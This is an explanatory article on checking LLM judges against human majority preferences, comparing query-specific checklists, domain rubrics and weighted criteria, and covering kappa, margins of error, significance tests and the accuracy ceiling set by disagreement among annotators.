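# Checking LLM judges against human majority preference: checklists, domain rubrics and weighted criteria

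## What does it mean to check an LLM judge against a human majority?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, prompted to grade other models' answers. It either scores one answer at a time or picks the better of two. To check the judge against a human majority, researchers show pairs of answers to several human annotators and ask each which answer is better. The answer most annotators choose is the majority label for that pair. The judge compares the same pairs, and its accuracy is the share on which it picks the majority label.

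An LLM judge's accuracy against the human majority depends on both the model and the developer's instructions. The developer can ask the model directly which answer is better (a direct judge) or give it a list of things to look for. The list may be the same for every medical question, or a model may write a new one for each question, and the items may be weighted equally or differently. Given different lists, the same model can pick different winners from the same two answers.

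### Why laboratories use judges, and why they check them

A program can check whether code passes its tests. No such test exists for a travel plan or a question about a rash, because many different answers would do. People can grade these answers, but slowly. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had experts from 44 occupations compare pieces of professional work for *GDPval*, and each comparison took over an hour on average. Their main results use nine comparisons per task for each model across 220 tasks, or 1,980 comparisons per model. They also trained a faster, cheaper automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

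Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, describes the trade-off in similar terms. Human grading is the gold standard, but it is expensive and often needs experts. Model grading scales and can handle free-form text, but its verdicts can change from one run to the next, so the guide advises calibrating a judge closely against human experts. Once the judge proves reliable, occasional human review is enough. This saves money because people label only a sample first, and the judge grades the rest.

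A judge can give the same verdict every time and still disagree with people. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), an evaluation of an AI dental hygiene coach, cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. It also notes that agreement varies with the task and with the expertise of the human raters. A judge's agreement with people on everyday chat is therefore weak evidence that it will agree with them on medical questions.

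### GPT-4 and the human voters of 2023

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the check its usual form. The paper compared two collections of human votes with the verdicts of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The first collection came from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects from creative writing to mathematics. Six models answered the questions, and 58 annotators, most of them graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. The second collection was another 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer.

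GPT-4 judged each pair of answers directly. Its prompt mentioned broad qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and required a short explanation followed by a choice of A, B or a tie. Judges tend to favour whichever answer comes first, so the researchers ran every pair in both orders and counted a win only when GPT-4 chose the same answer both times.

GPT-4 agreed with a randomly chosen annotator 85% of the time on the first turn of the MT-Bench questions, excluding ties. Two annotators agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, these figures fell to 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random guessing.

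It is tempting to read 85 against 81 as a sign that GPT-4 judged better than the annotators did, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Of the three possible pairs of voters only one pair agrees, so agreement among the people is one third. A judge that picks A agrees with two voters out of three. Zheng and colleagues therefore added a comparison with the majority vote, awarding half a point where the votes split evenly, and GPT-4 matched the majority 85% of the time as well. (Disagreement among annotators also limits how high any judge can score.)

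The result also depends on which models are compared. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators 70% of the time when two models were evenly matched and nearly 100% when one was much stronger, so a judge will look better on a set of unevenly matched pairs. The human votes were not entirely firm either. When annotators saw a GPT-4 verdict that contradicted their own, they called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

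The same study shows how an unchecked judge can go wrong. The researchers took answers that included a numbered list and padded each one with a rephrased copy of the list, which added length but no information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each rated the padded answer higher 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. All three models are old now, but a judge with the same bias could give stable verdicts with fluent explanations, and its scores would not reveal the problem.

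### Criteria, weights and the total score

A direct judge leaves it unclear what its verdict rests on. The alternative is to split the question into criteria. A criterion is one statement about an answer that a reader can check, such as "warns of the drug interaction". A rubric is a set of criteria for grading, and a checklist is a rubric whose items call for a yes or a no. The judge's decision on whether an answer meets a criterion is the criterion verdict. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes software that puts each criterion to the judge in a separate call, so that the judge's impression of one quality is less likely to affect its verdict on another.

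Someone then has to turn the verdicts into a total. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, write the score of an answer as

s = Σ w_k v_k

where the sum runs over all the criteria. The term v_k is 1 if the answer meets criterion k and 0 if it does not. The term w_k is the weight of criterion k, meaning how much it counts. No weight is negative and together they add up to 1, so the score lies between 0 and 1. With uniform weights each of K criteria gets 1/K, and the score is simply the fraction of criteria that the answer meets. People often write weights as whole numbers, 5 for one criterion and 1 for another, and divide by their total at the end. Some schemes depart from the formula: Rao and Callison-Burch also allow negative weights, which subtract from the score when an answer contains a particular fault.

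To compare two answers, the judge scores both with the same criteria and weights, and the answer with the higher score wins. The size of the gap doesn't matter, so a win by 0.51 to 0.50 counts as much as a win by 1 to 0. Equal scores count as a tie, which Yang and colleagues give half credit against the majority label.

The weights alone can decide which answer wins. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a visitor who wants to know how to get to a campus. Answer A names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. Answer B recommends one option in no more than twelve words. Each answer meets two of the four criteria and fails the other two. If the criteria on travel options and cost carry 0.35 each and the other two 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, B wins by the same margin, although the verdict on each criterion is unchanged.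 A rubric that lists the four criteria without a rule for trading them off doesn't favor either answer, and equal weights produce a tie.

For this reason, a check on criterion verdicts cannot replace a check on preferences. In *MKA* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents on professional tasks, the automated grader and human raters gave the same pass-or-fail verdict on a criterion 96.2% of the time, and the human raters agreed with each other 99.8% of the time. Both rates are far above the 66% and 71% that Patwardhan and colleagues found when the question was which piece of work was better. The tasks differ, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it seems natural that people would agree more readily on whether an answer mentions the cost than on which answer they prefer. A judge could get every criterion verdict right and still pick the answer that most people reject, because the criteria leave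 out something people care about or the weights misstate how much it matters to them.

### Three ways to instruct the judge

For a query-specific checklist, a language model writes new criteria for every query. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, instructed the model to write items that can be answered yes or no, with yes meaning success. Each item had to relate to an essential requirement of the task and use specific wording drawn from the query. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *WildBench*, had two models write five to ten questions per query, and people then reviewed the questions. The checklist for one query, a request for a long, poetic essay on the G20 summit, included whether the essay exceeded 1,200 words and whether it contained ancient Indian historical references.

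Such checklists are sometimes called "generic", which is confusing because their items can be very specific, such as one about ancient Indian history. The word refers to the prompt that produces the checklist, which is the same for a poem, a spreadsheet formula and a question about medicines, and contains no knowledge of any field. The checklist will probably include whatever the user spelled out. It will include a point the user did not know to raise only if the model writing the checklist happens to generate it.

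Developers also differ in what they do with a finished checklist. Some add up the verdicts with the formula above. Furuhashi and colleagues had the judge answer each item and then give an overall verdict, and Lin and colleagues put the checklist into the judge's prompt as guidance. In both designs the judge can weigh the items in any way, so there are no stated weights to inspect.

A domain rubric is a fixed set of criteria that the judge applies to every query in a field. Someone who knows the field can write it once and include points a competent answer should cover even if the user doesn't mention them. With uniform weights, every criterion counts equally.

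A weighted domain rubric has the same criteria as an unweighted one, but some count more than others toward the total. The weights may come from experts, a language model or past human votes. In ResearcherBench, a test of AI research assistants that Rao and Callison-Burch used, experts weighted each criterion from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (a core finding). They wrote separate criteria for each of the 65 questions, so weights do not require a domain-wide rubric. Researchers can therefore add weights without changing whether the criteria are shared across a domain, and if they change both at once, they cannot tell which made the difference.

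The choice of criteria can matter more than the choice of judge. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), several models graded the same reports, once with handwritten checks and once with checks generated by a model. The judges passed between 95.8% and 100% of the correct reports with the handwritten checks, but between 0 and 4.2% with the generated ones. Pass rates therefore differed much more between the two sets of checks than between judges. However, the judges were grading single reports, not choosing between two answers.

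### An invented example

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood-pressure medicine. The answers, criteria and votes in this example are made up.

Answer A is a plain block of text that warns that the two medicines can interact and advises the user to ask a pharmacist. Answer B is tidy and friendly, with headings and suggestions for other painkillers, but it leaves out both the interaction and the advice to ask a pharmacist.

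A general-purpose prompt produces a checklist of five items: the answer addresses both medicines, says directly whether the user can take them together, mentions the dose, has a clear layout, and uses a reassuring tone. Both answers meet the three content items, but only B meets the two on layout and tone, so A gets 3 and B gets 5. An answer can meet the second item by being direct, even if it is wrong.

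The domain rubric has four criteria: the answer explains the interaction risk, advises the user to ask a pharmacist, is easy to read, and offers alternatives. Answer A meets the first two, and answer B meets the last two. If each criterion has a weight of 1, they tie at 2 points each. If the weights are instead 5 for the interaction risk, 3 for the pharmacist, and 1 each for readability and alternatives, A gets 8 points and B gets 2.

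| Protocol | Answer A | Answer B | Judge's choice | Credit if most people prefer A | Credit if most people prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-specific checklist | 3 of 5 (0.6) | 5 of 5 (1.0) | B | 0 | 1 |
| Domain rubric, uniform weights | 2 of 4 (0.5) | 2 of 4 (0.5) | Tie | ½ | ½ |
| Domain rubric, weights 5, 3, 1, 1 | 8 of 10 (0.8) | 2 of 10 (0.2) | A | 1 | 0 |

Yang and colleagues give a starker example of the danger of equal weights. An answer that gets the capital of France wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing line scores higher than one that correctly names Paris. In another of their examples, three overlapping criteria reward the same recommendation three times. Equal weights therefore still make some qualities count more than others, depending on how many criteria the rubric's author happened to write about each.

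The scores alone don't show which protocol was right about the ibuprofen question, so seven annotators read the two answers and vote. If five choose A, the weighted rubric gets one point, the uniform rubric half a point and the checklist none. One pair is very little evidence, so researchers repeat the comparison over many pairs, average each protocol's points to get its accuracy, and account for the agreement expected by chance.

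The annotators might also choose B. Perhaps five of the seven like the clear layout and do not notice that the warning is missing. The checklist then gets credit for matching the majority and the weighted rubric does not, whatever a pharmacist would have said.

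## How is agreement measured, and how many labelled pairs does a comparison need?

One pair of answers is not enough to assess a judge, so a validation study uses hundreds or thousands of pairs. The procedure is simple, but several choices in it can change the agreement percentage by more than a change in the judge's instructions does.

### A validation study, step by step

The researchers first sample queries from the kind of traffic the judge will grade and collect two answers to each. If the judge will later choose between two versions of one medical assistant, the answers should come from models about as close in quality as those versions. Ideally each pair has its own query. A judge that misunderstands a query will probably get every pair built on it wrong, so five pairs on one query are weaker evidence than five pairs on five different queries.

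Several annotators then compare each pair without seeing the models' names, the judge's verdict or one another's votes. Each annotator should also see the answers in random order. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reports a small study in which people chose between formatted and plain versions of the same 30 answers. One volunteer picked "Response 1" all 30 times. Because the order was random, those votes split into 14 for the formatted version and 16 for the plain one, and Soumik excluded them. With a fixed order, all 30 votes would have gone to the same version and looked like a strong preference.

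Counting the votes gives the majority label. An odd number of annotators rules out an even split only if they can't vote for a tie. If they can, three annotators might vote A, B and tie, so the researchers need a rule for such pairs before they start counting.

The judge then compares every pair in both orders, as GPT-4 did for Zheng and colleagues. The effect of the swap depends on the model. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested judges from four older open-weight model families and found that 55.4% of verdicts reversed after the swap. A judge that chose at random between the two answers would reverse only half, so the order of the answers must have driven many of these reversals. Newer models are often steadier. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 changed its verdict on 3.8% of MT-Bench pairs, although the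 small model Qwen 3 8B still did so on 18.9%.

When a judge's verdicts from the two answer orders conflict, researchers usually record a tie and must then decide how to score it. Yang and colleagues give half credit, the average of one right verdict and one wrong one. Exact matching gives no credit unless people also judged the pair a tie. Soumik used exact matching on LLMBar, a set of tricky pairs in which one answer is clearly better, and swapping the order lowered the accuracy of all five judges. GPT-4o fell from 73.4% to 62.3% because exact matching counted its order-dependent verdicts as errors, even those that were right in the original order, and not because it had become worse at comparing answers.

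Pairs that the human labellers marked as ties cause a larger discrepancy, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing how ties were treated. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o agreed with the human labels 65.0% of the time in Soumik's study and 83.2% of the time in Norman and colleagues' study. Soumik kept the human ties, which made up 97 of the 400 labels. GPT-4o called a tie on only 14 pairs, so it was marked wrong on nearly all of those 97. Norman and colleagues left the human ties out. If GPT-4o is right on 83.2% of the other 303 pairs, that is 252 pairs, or 63% of the full 400, so the treatment of ties could account for almost the whole gap.

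### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of pairs to which two raters give the same label. When one rater is the judge and the other is the human majority, percent agreement is the judge's accuracy. It has an obvious weakness, which is that two raters who pay no attention will still agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is percent agreement, written as a fraction, and p_e is chance agreement, the rate at which the two raters would agree by luck. Multiplying the two raters' shares for each label and adding up the products gives p_e.

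Suppose a judge and a human majority agree on 80 of 100 pairs, and each picks A 50 times and B 50 times. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. Now suppose they still agree on 80 pairs, but each picks A 90 times. Chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about −0.11. All 80 agreements are now on A, and the judge chose A on all ten pairs where people preferred B.

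Kappa also depends on how the labels are distributed. RewardBench is a set of pairs in which one answer is known to be better, and its standard loading code always puts that answer first. The correct label is therefore always A, and kappa is exactly 0 for every judge, however good. When Norman and colleagues shuffled the order, kappas ranged from 0.616 to 0.898.

The same problem can affect any study of two systems. If the labels are "first answer" and "second answer" in shuffled order, each is correct about half the time, and kappa is roughly twice the accuracy minus one. It then adds nothing to the accuracy. If the labels are "model X" and "model Y", and X usually wins, kappa becomes a test of whether the judge can spot the pairs that X loses. This is a harder test, and *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) notes that kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when one model wins most of the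 samples. Kappas from studies that label their pairs differently are not comparable, and fixed cut-offs are risky for the same reason. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, repeats the common convention that a kappa above 0.6 is substantial. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) instead compares each judge with the kappa that human annotators reached with one another on the same material, which was 0.801. (Agreement between people as a yardstick has complications of its own.)

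### What the cross-benchmark study found

Norman and colleagues set out to show that exact matching is a poor way to validate judges. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models on MT-Bench, RewardBench and JudgeBench (whose labels record which answer is objectively correct). On MT-Bench, every judge's exact-match score was 33.8 to 41.3 points higher than its kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.511, and matched the human label 84.9% of the time.

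The paper attributes this gap to chance agreement, but that can't be the whole explanation. If the labels A, B and tie were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. With two equally common labels, kappa would be 0.70. The reported kappas are nearer 0.48. Most of the gap probably arises because the exact-match score leaves out the human ties while kappa seems to include them, so the two figures describe different sets of pairs. The advice to report kappa is still sound.

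Two other findings don't depend on this comparison. Judges that did well on one benchmark often did badly on another. For example, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth by kappa on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. A judge could also be very consistent but biased. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability of the judges tested (0.992, where 1 is perfect), yet it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time. Norman and colleagues recommend that people validating a judge report kappa beside raw agreement, swap the order of the answers, repeat the run at least three times, and use at least two benchmarks, one about preferences and one about correctness.

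### Preferences, criteria and rankings

Papers use "human agreement" for three measurements, which can give different results: whether the judge prefers the same answer as people, whether it gives the same verdict on a single criterion, and whether it ranks whole systems in the same order. Here, "judge accuracy" means only agreement on preferences.

Agreement on individual criteria can be good or bad without much effect on which answer wins. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (Sood, Gardiner and Condell, 2026), which covers meeting summaries, two annotators checked 741 of a judge's decisions about single facts. Their kappa with each other was 0.79 to 0.84. Their kappa with the judge was 0.71 to 0.76 on completeness and 0.57 to 0.63 on faithfulness and conciseness. Where both annotators disagreed with the judge, the judge had been too lenient 87% to 94% of the time. This leniency matters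 a great deal for a summary's absolute score, but much of it may cancel out in a comparison of two summaries.

A judge that often disagrees with humans on single pairs can still rank systems much as they do, because its errors can average out. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges compare 4,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, each with one human vote. They ranked the nine systems by each judge's verdicts and by the votes, then compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a kappa of only 0.27 with the voters, but its ranking reached a tau of 0.89, which means that two of the 36 pairs of systems were in the wrong order. The judges' kappas were low partly because the sample contained no human ties, so every tie a judge declared counted as a disagreement. Ties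 made up between 12% and 22% of the judges' verdicts.

But averaging doesn't always make up for a weak judge. GPT-6 Luna had a kappa of 0.05 and a tau of 0.17, and it put 15 of the 36 pairs of systems in the wrong order. Han and Kim had predicted a median tau above 0.8 across the judges, but the median was 0.67.

A high ranking correlation can also be easy to achieve. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a paper on search engines, notes that adding more systems of varied quality raises the correlation, even if the judge cannot separate the best ones. In *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025), people labelled some of the documents that search systems had returned, and a crude baseline assumed that all the others were irrelevant. The baseline's agreement with the human labels was worse than chance, but its ranking of systems still had a correlation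 of 0.70 with the human ranking. Someone choosing between a checklist and a domain rubric therefore needs to measure accuracy on individual pairs, because two protocols can produce the same ranking while disagreeing about many answers.

### The AI co-scientist study

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues at Meta, 2025) reports agreement on both preferences and criteria for the same judges and experts. The researchers trained a language model to write research plans. A copy of the original model graded each plan against criteria that another model had extracted from a published paper, and plans that met more criteria earned a higher reward. To test whether the plans had improved, the researchers recruited 25 machine-learning experts. For each of 100 research goals, three experts compared a plan from the trained model with one from the original, with 45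 minutes allotted to each comparison, or 225 hours in total.

The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of their comparisons. Three LLM judges compared the same plans, with these results against the expert majority:

| Judge | Agreement with the expert majority | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 75.3% ± 9.4 | 0.44 ± 0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% ± 9.2 | 0.27 ± 0.23 |
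| Claude 4 Sonnet | 50.0% ± 10.6 | 0.08 ± 0.16 |
| Majority of the three judges | 69.2% ± 9.4 | 0.30 ± 0.20 |

GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini are 1.4 points apart in agreement but far apart in kappa. In an automated comparison on machine learning research goals, Gemini preferred the trained model's plan 80% of the time, against 62% for GPT-5-Thinking. These rates and the kappas imply that the expert majority preferred the trained model's plan on roughly 74% of the pairs. A judge that chose that plan every time would have agreed with the experts about as often as Gemini did. GPT-5-Thinking's kappa is better evidence that it can tell which plan experts prefer, but with margins of error of nine points, the study can't establish which judge is more accurate.

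The experts and judges also compared the plans on separate qualities, such as soundness and feasibility. Claude 4 Sonnet agreed with the majority 78.0% of the time on how well a plan addressed the requirements, but its kappa was −0.085, the same pattern as in the invented example above. If Goel and colleagues had labelled the plans by shuffled position instead of by model, the same verdicts would have given a kappa of about 0.56. GPT-5-Thinking had almost identical kappas on the requirements and on clarity, 0.326 and 0.325, although its agreement was 83.6% on the requirements and 65.8% on clarity.

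On single rubric items, the judges were much stricter than the experts. They agreed with 89% to 98% of the experts' majority verdicts that a plan failed an item, but only 22% to 49% of the verdicts that it passed. The experts tended to pass an item if the plan addressed it even imperfectly. The automated grading passed an item only if the relevant part of the plan violated none of seven guidelines, which included having no overlooked flaws and a well-justified rationale. GPT-5-Thinking matched the experts' overall preferences best but had the lowest agreement on rubric items, about 39%, so anyone who checked only the rubric items would have rejected it. The preference verdicts came from a separate prompt, so the strictness on rubric items did not directly affect them.

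### Margins of error

The 95% margin of error on an accuracy p measured on n pairs is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

An accuracy of 79% measured on 300 pairs has a margin of error of 4.6 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 84%. With 100 pairs, the margin is 8 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs, so a margin of 2 points would take about 1,600.

The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. Suppose the 300 pairs come from 60 queries with five pairs each, and the judge's errors within a query have a correlation of 0.1. The 300 pairs then give only as much information as about 214 independent ones, and the margin grows to 5.5 points. The formula is also an approximation that works poorly on small samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) tests alternatives for evaluations with fewer than 100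 items, and the resulting software reports no statistics for evaluations with fewer than 15.

### Comparing two protocols on the same pairs

If a domain rubric scores 79% and a checklist 76% on the same 300 pairs, their margins of error overlap heavily, but that doesn't show the two are equally good. The comparison depends on the pairs that only one protocol gets right. Most pairs are easy or hard for both, so they don't help show which is better.

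McNemar's test uses only the pairs that one protocol gets right and the other gets wrong. If the protocols were equally accurate, each such pair would be equally likely to favor either one. The exact version, which *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses to compare judges, calculates how often a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. The test needs a verdict from both protocols on every pair, so the researchers leave out any pair that either protocol failed to judge. McNemar's test handles only right and wrong verdicts, so half credit for ties needs another method, such as a paired test on the scores.

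If the rubric and the checklist differ in correctness on 30 of the 300 pairs, and the rubric is right on 20 of those and the checklist on 10, the rubric's accuracy is 3.3 points higher. Thirty fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly about 10% of the time, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level.

When two prompts are compared, the balance between corrected and new errors matters more than their total number. Soumik tested a bare prompt against one that combined a rubric, step-by-step reasoning and order swapping, on 400 MT-Bench pairs. For Claude Sonnet 4, the longer prompt corrected 69 of the bare prompt's errors and introduced 23 new ones, a clear gain of 11.5 points. For GPT-4o, it corrected 42 and introduced 39, so accuracy barely changed even though a fifth of the pairs switched between right and wrong.

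The number of pairs a study needs follows from the same idea. Let d be the share of pairs on which the two protocols differ in correctness and g the true gain in accuracy. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% level (80% power), the study needs about

n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − g²))² / g²

pairs. If the protocols differ on 10% of pairs and the gain is 3 points, this comes to about 870.

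| True gain in accuracy | Pairs needed if the protocols differ on 10% | Pairs needed if they differ on 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,960 | 3,920 |
| 3 points | 870 | 1,740 |
| 5 points | 310 | 630 |

The 10% column may be optimistic. In the comparisons that Soumik reports in detail, one prompt was right and the other wrong on 9% to 24% of pairs. Soumik estimates that 400 pairs can reveal a gain of 4 to 5 points, but this assumes that the prompts differ in correctness on only 40 to 50 of them. If they differed on 80, the gain would have to be about 6 points.

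Testing each protocol on its own set of pairs would take far more pairs, about 3,040 per protocol to tell 76% from 79%. Commey's rule of thumb is 400 to 600 cases per condition for a 5-point difference. That is reasonable when both protocols judge the same pairs, but too low for separate sets, where telling 75% from 80% takes about 1,090 per condition.

Labelling even 870 pairs would take almost 2,000 hours at the pace of the co-scientist study, where three experts spent 45 minutes each on every pair. This is probably one reason expert studies tend to be small, and why many cannot detect the gains a better rubric might realistically bring. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, says there is very little guidance on how much human review a validation needs, and suggests devoting more of it to the kinds of items where the judge's ratings predict human ratings poorly.

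Even after validation on a large sample, a judge's verdicts can't safely be treated as human ones. Arawjo simulated studies that compared systems on raw judge scores and found that, for many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when judge and humans agreed almost perfectly. If a judge has little random error but a slight bias toward one system's formatting, it will consistently score that system higher, and a significance test will detect the difference. Arawjo's remedy is to keep a set of human labels for the new comparison, use them to estimate the judge's bias, and correct the result.

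### Fixing the criteria before the test

These calculations all assume that the researchers chose the criteria and weights without looking at the test labels. Suppose they write 20 versions of a rubric, try them all on the same 300 pairs and report the best. Even if all 20 are equally accurate, and any two differ in correctness on 10% of pairs, luck alone will make the winner look about 2.4 points better than it is, which is most of the 3-point gain they hoped to find. Weights increase this risk, because there are endless ways to set them and some will fit chance patterns in any 300 votes.

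The usual protection is to split the labelled pairs. Researchers write and revise the rubric on a development set, freeze the criteria, weights, prompt and tie rule, then run the judge on the test set once. Pairs that share a query belong on the same side of the split. Arawjo observes that LLM-judge tools rarely separate the data for adjusting a judge from the data for validating it. Han and Kim set aside 1,000 pairs for checking their pipeline and froze the prompt, tie rule and analysis code before requesting any verdict on the other 4,000. After seeing some of the results, they dropped one planned judge and changed how the judges' majority vote worked, and they disclosed both changes.

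Researchers who test several frozen protocols need a stricter significance threshold, since 20 tests at the 5% level produce one false positive on average even when no protocol is better than another. Soumik made 20 comparisons between prompts on MT-Bench. Five were significant at the 5% level, and three of those remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

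## How accurate can a judge be when the annotators disagree?

The calculations so far treat the majority label as the right answer. But if three annotators split two to one, another three might have preferred the other answer, and even a perfect judge would then be marked wrong. Disagreement among annotators therefore limits the accuracy any judge can reach. Researchers often set this limit at pairwise human agreement, the chance that two annotators drawn at random prefer the same answer. By this reasoning, if two people agree only 71% of the time, a judge can't do better than 71% either.

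This is a mistake. Pairwise agreement is the lowest value the ceiling can take, and the true ceiling can be some 20 points higher.

### A supposed bound of 71.4%

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected expert preferences between "deep research" reports, the long documents that an AI system writes after searching the web. For each query, they generated several reports and kept the best two, to avoid pairs in which one report was obviously weak. Three experts from a pool of 16 then independently chose the report they preferred overall in each of the 5,651 pairs. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs.

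The researchers used most of these votes to train a rubric generator, a model that writes weighted criteria for each query. They rewarded the generator when its criteria scored the experts' preferred report higher. On pairs held out from training, its rubrics picked the majority's report 65.68% of the time. Lv and colleagues call the 71.4% "a practical upper bound" for any model trained on these labels, and conclude that the remaining errors come largely from ambiguous pairs rather than limits of the model. If they are right, fewer than six points are left to gain, and a team might reasonably stop trying to improve the generator.

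*Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also treats agreement between annotators as the ceiling for its judge, but measures it with kappa instead of percentages. Three annotators decided whether suggestions for improving a website were useful, and their average kappa with one another was 0.724. The judge's kappa with the majority was 0.48, which the researchers describe as 67% of human agreement. But the annotators seem to have reached 0.724 only after debating the cases on which they disagreed. In their independent first round, agreement was 0.38 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for more than two raters. The judge would have been above a ceiling set by that first round.

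### Deriving the ceiling

Take one pair of answers, and let p be the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers the first. Agreement depends on how lopsided opinion is, whichever answer it favors, so let

d = |2p − 1|

This is 0 when people are evenly divided and 1 when everyone prefers the same answer. Two annotators agree if both prefer the first answer or both prefer the second, which happens with probability

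p² + (1 − p)² = (1 + d²)/2

Now imagine an ideal judge that always names the more popular answer. It can't know how the particular annotators in the study will vote, but without that knowledge no judge can do better. Its chance of matching a single annotator is the popular answer's share of opinion,

q = (1 + d)/2

It matches the majority of three annotators if at least two of them prefer the popular answer, and the probability of that is

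q³ + 3q²(1 − q) = 1/2 + (3d − d³)/4

For a whole study, each of these quantities is an average over all the pairs.

Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A. Then d is 0.6, and two annotators agree 68% of the time. A judge that picks A matches one annotator 80% of the time and the majority of three almost 90% of the time. Two annotators agree less often because both of their votes are noisy. The ideal judge adds no noise, and taking a majority vote removes some of the annotators' noise.

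On any pair, the ceiling against the majority is higher than pairwise agreement by

d(1 − d)(3 + d)/4

This difference is never negative, and it is zero only when d is 0 or 1. Pairwise agreement therefore equals the ceiling only when annotators are either unanimous or evenly split on every pair.

In the deep-research study, agreement of 71.4% means that d² averages 0.428. If all the pairs are equally contested, d is 0.654 for each pair, so people split about 83 to 17. The ceiling is then 82.7% against a single expert and 92.1% against the majority of three. These are the highest possible ceilings for this level of agreement, because any variation between pairs lowers them. The ceiling is lowest, at 71.4%, when everyone agrees on 42.8% of the pairs and the rest are coin flips, because the ideal judge gets all of the first group and half of the second right.

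So the rubric generator's 65.68% could mean quite different things. If the ceiling is 71.4%, the generator has covered 73% of the distance from coin flipping to the best possible score. If the ceiling is 92.1%, it has covered 37%. (The test set has roughly 565 pairs, so the accuracy itself has a margin of error of about 4 points.)

The reported figures also cast some doubt on the conclusion that ambiguous pairs explain most of the errors. Suppose the test set has the usual share of unanimous pairs, and the generator's rubrics do no better than chance on the pairs that split the experts two to one. To reach 65.68% accuracy overall, the rubrics must then be wrong on about 23% of the unanimous pairs, which would account for nearly two fifths of all the errors. If the rubrics do better than chance on the split pairs, they must do even worse on the unanimous ones. Three experts choosing at random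 would agree a quarter of the time, so some of this unanimity is luck, but there still seems to be plenty of room for a better model.

The derivation assumes that annotators can't vote for a tie and that the annotators for each pair are drawn independently from the same population. The deep-research study roughly meets the second assumption, since it rotated its experts from pair to pair. A study in which the same three people label everything violates it, because a judge could learn their tastes and predict their majority better than the formula allows. Annotators who discuss their votes also violate it.

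The formula doesn't distinguish between real differences of opinion and carelessness, though both occur. Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, showed five experts some answers twice, and on average the experts repeated their earlier rating only 82% of the time.

### What more votes would show

Three votes per pair aren't enough to determine where in the range the ceiling lies. With two possible answers, the votes are either 3–0 or 2–1, so the only thing to count is the share of unanimous pairs, U. Pairwise agreement is then (1 + 2U)/3. The 57.8% unanimous share therefore adds almost nothing to the 71.4% agreement, since each can be calculated from the other, apart from a half-point discrepancy in the reported figures. Labelling another 5,000 pairs with three votes each would make both numbers more precise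 but wouldn't narrow the range.

Breaking agreement down by topic doesn't help much either. In the deep-research study, kappa varied from 0.348 for the arts to 0.503 for law and regulation. If the pairs within each topic were all alike, this variation would lower the 92.1% ceiling by less than half a point. The ceiling depends on how much individual pairs differ, which topic averages don't show.

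More votes on the same pairs do reveal it. The table shows three invented populations of pairs, all with 71.4% pairwise agreement. The populations give the same result with three votes per pair, but not with five.

| How opinion divides | Unanimous with three votes | Ceiling against a three-vote majority | Five votes split 5–0 | 4–1 | 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83 to 17 on every pair | 57% | 92% | 39% | 41% | 20% |
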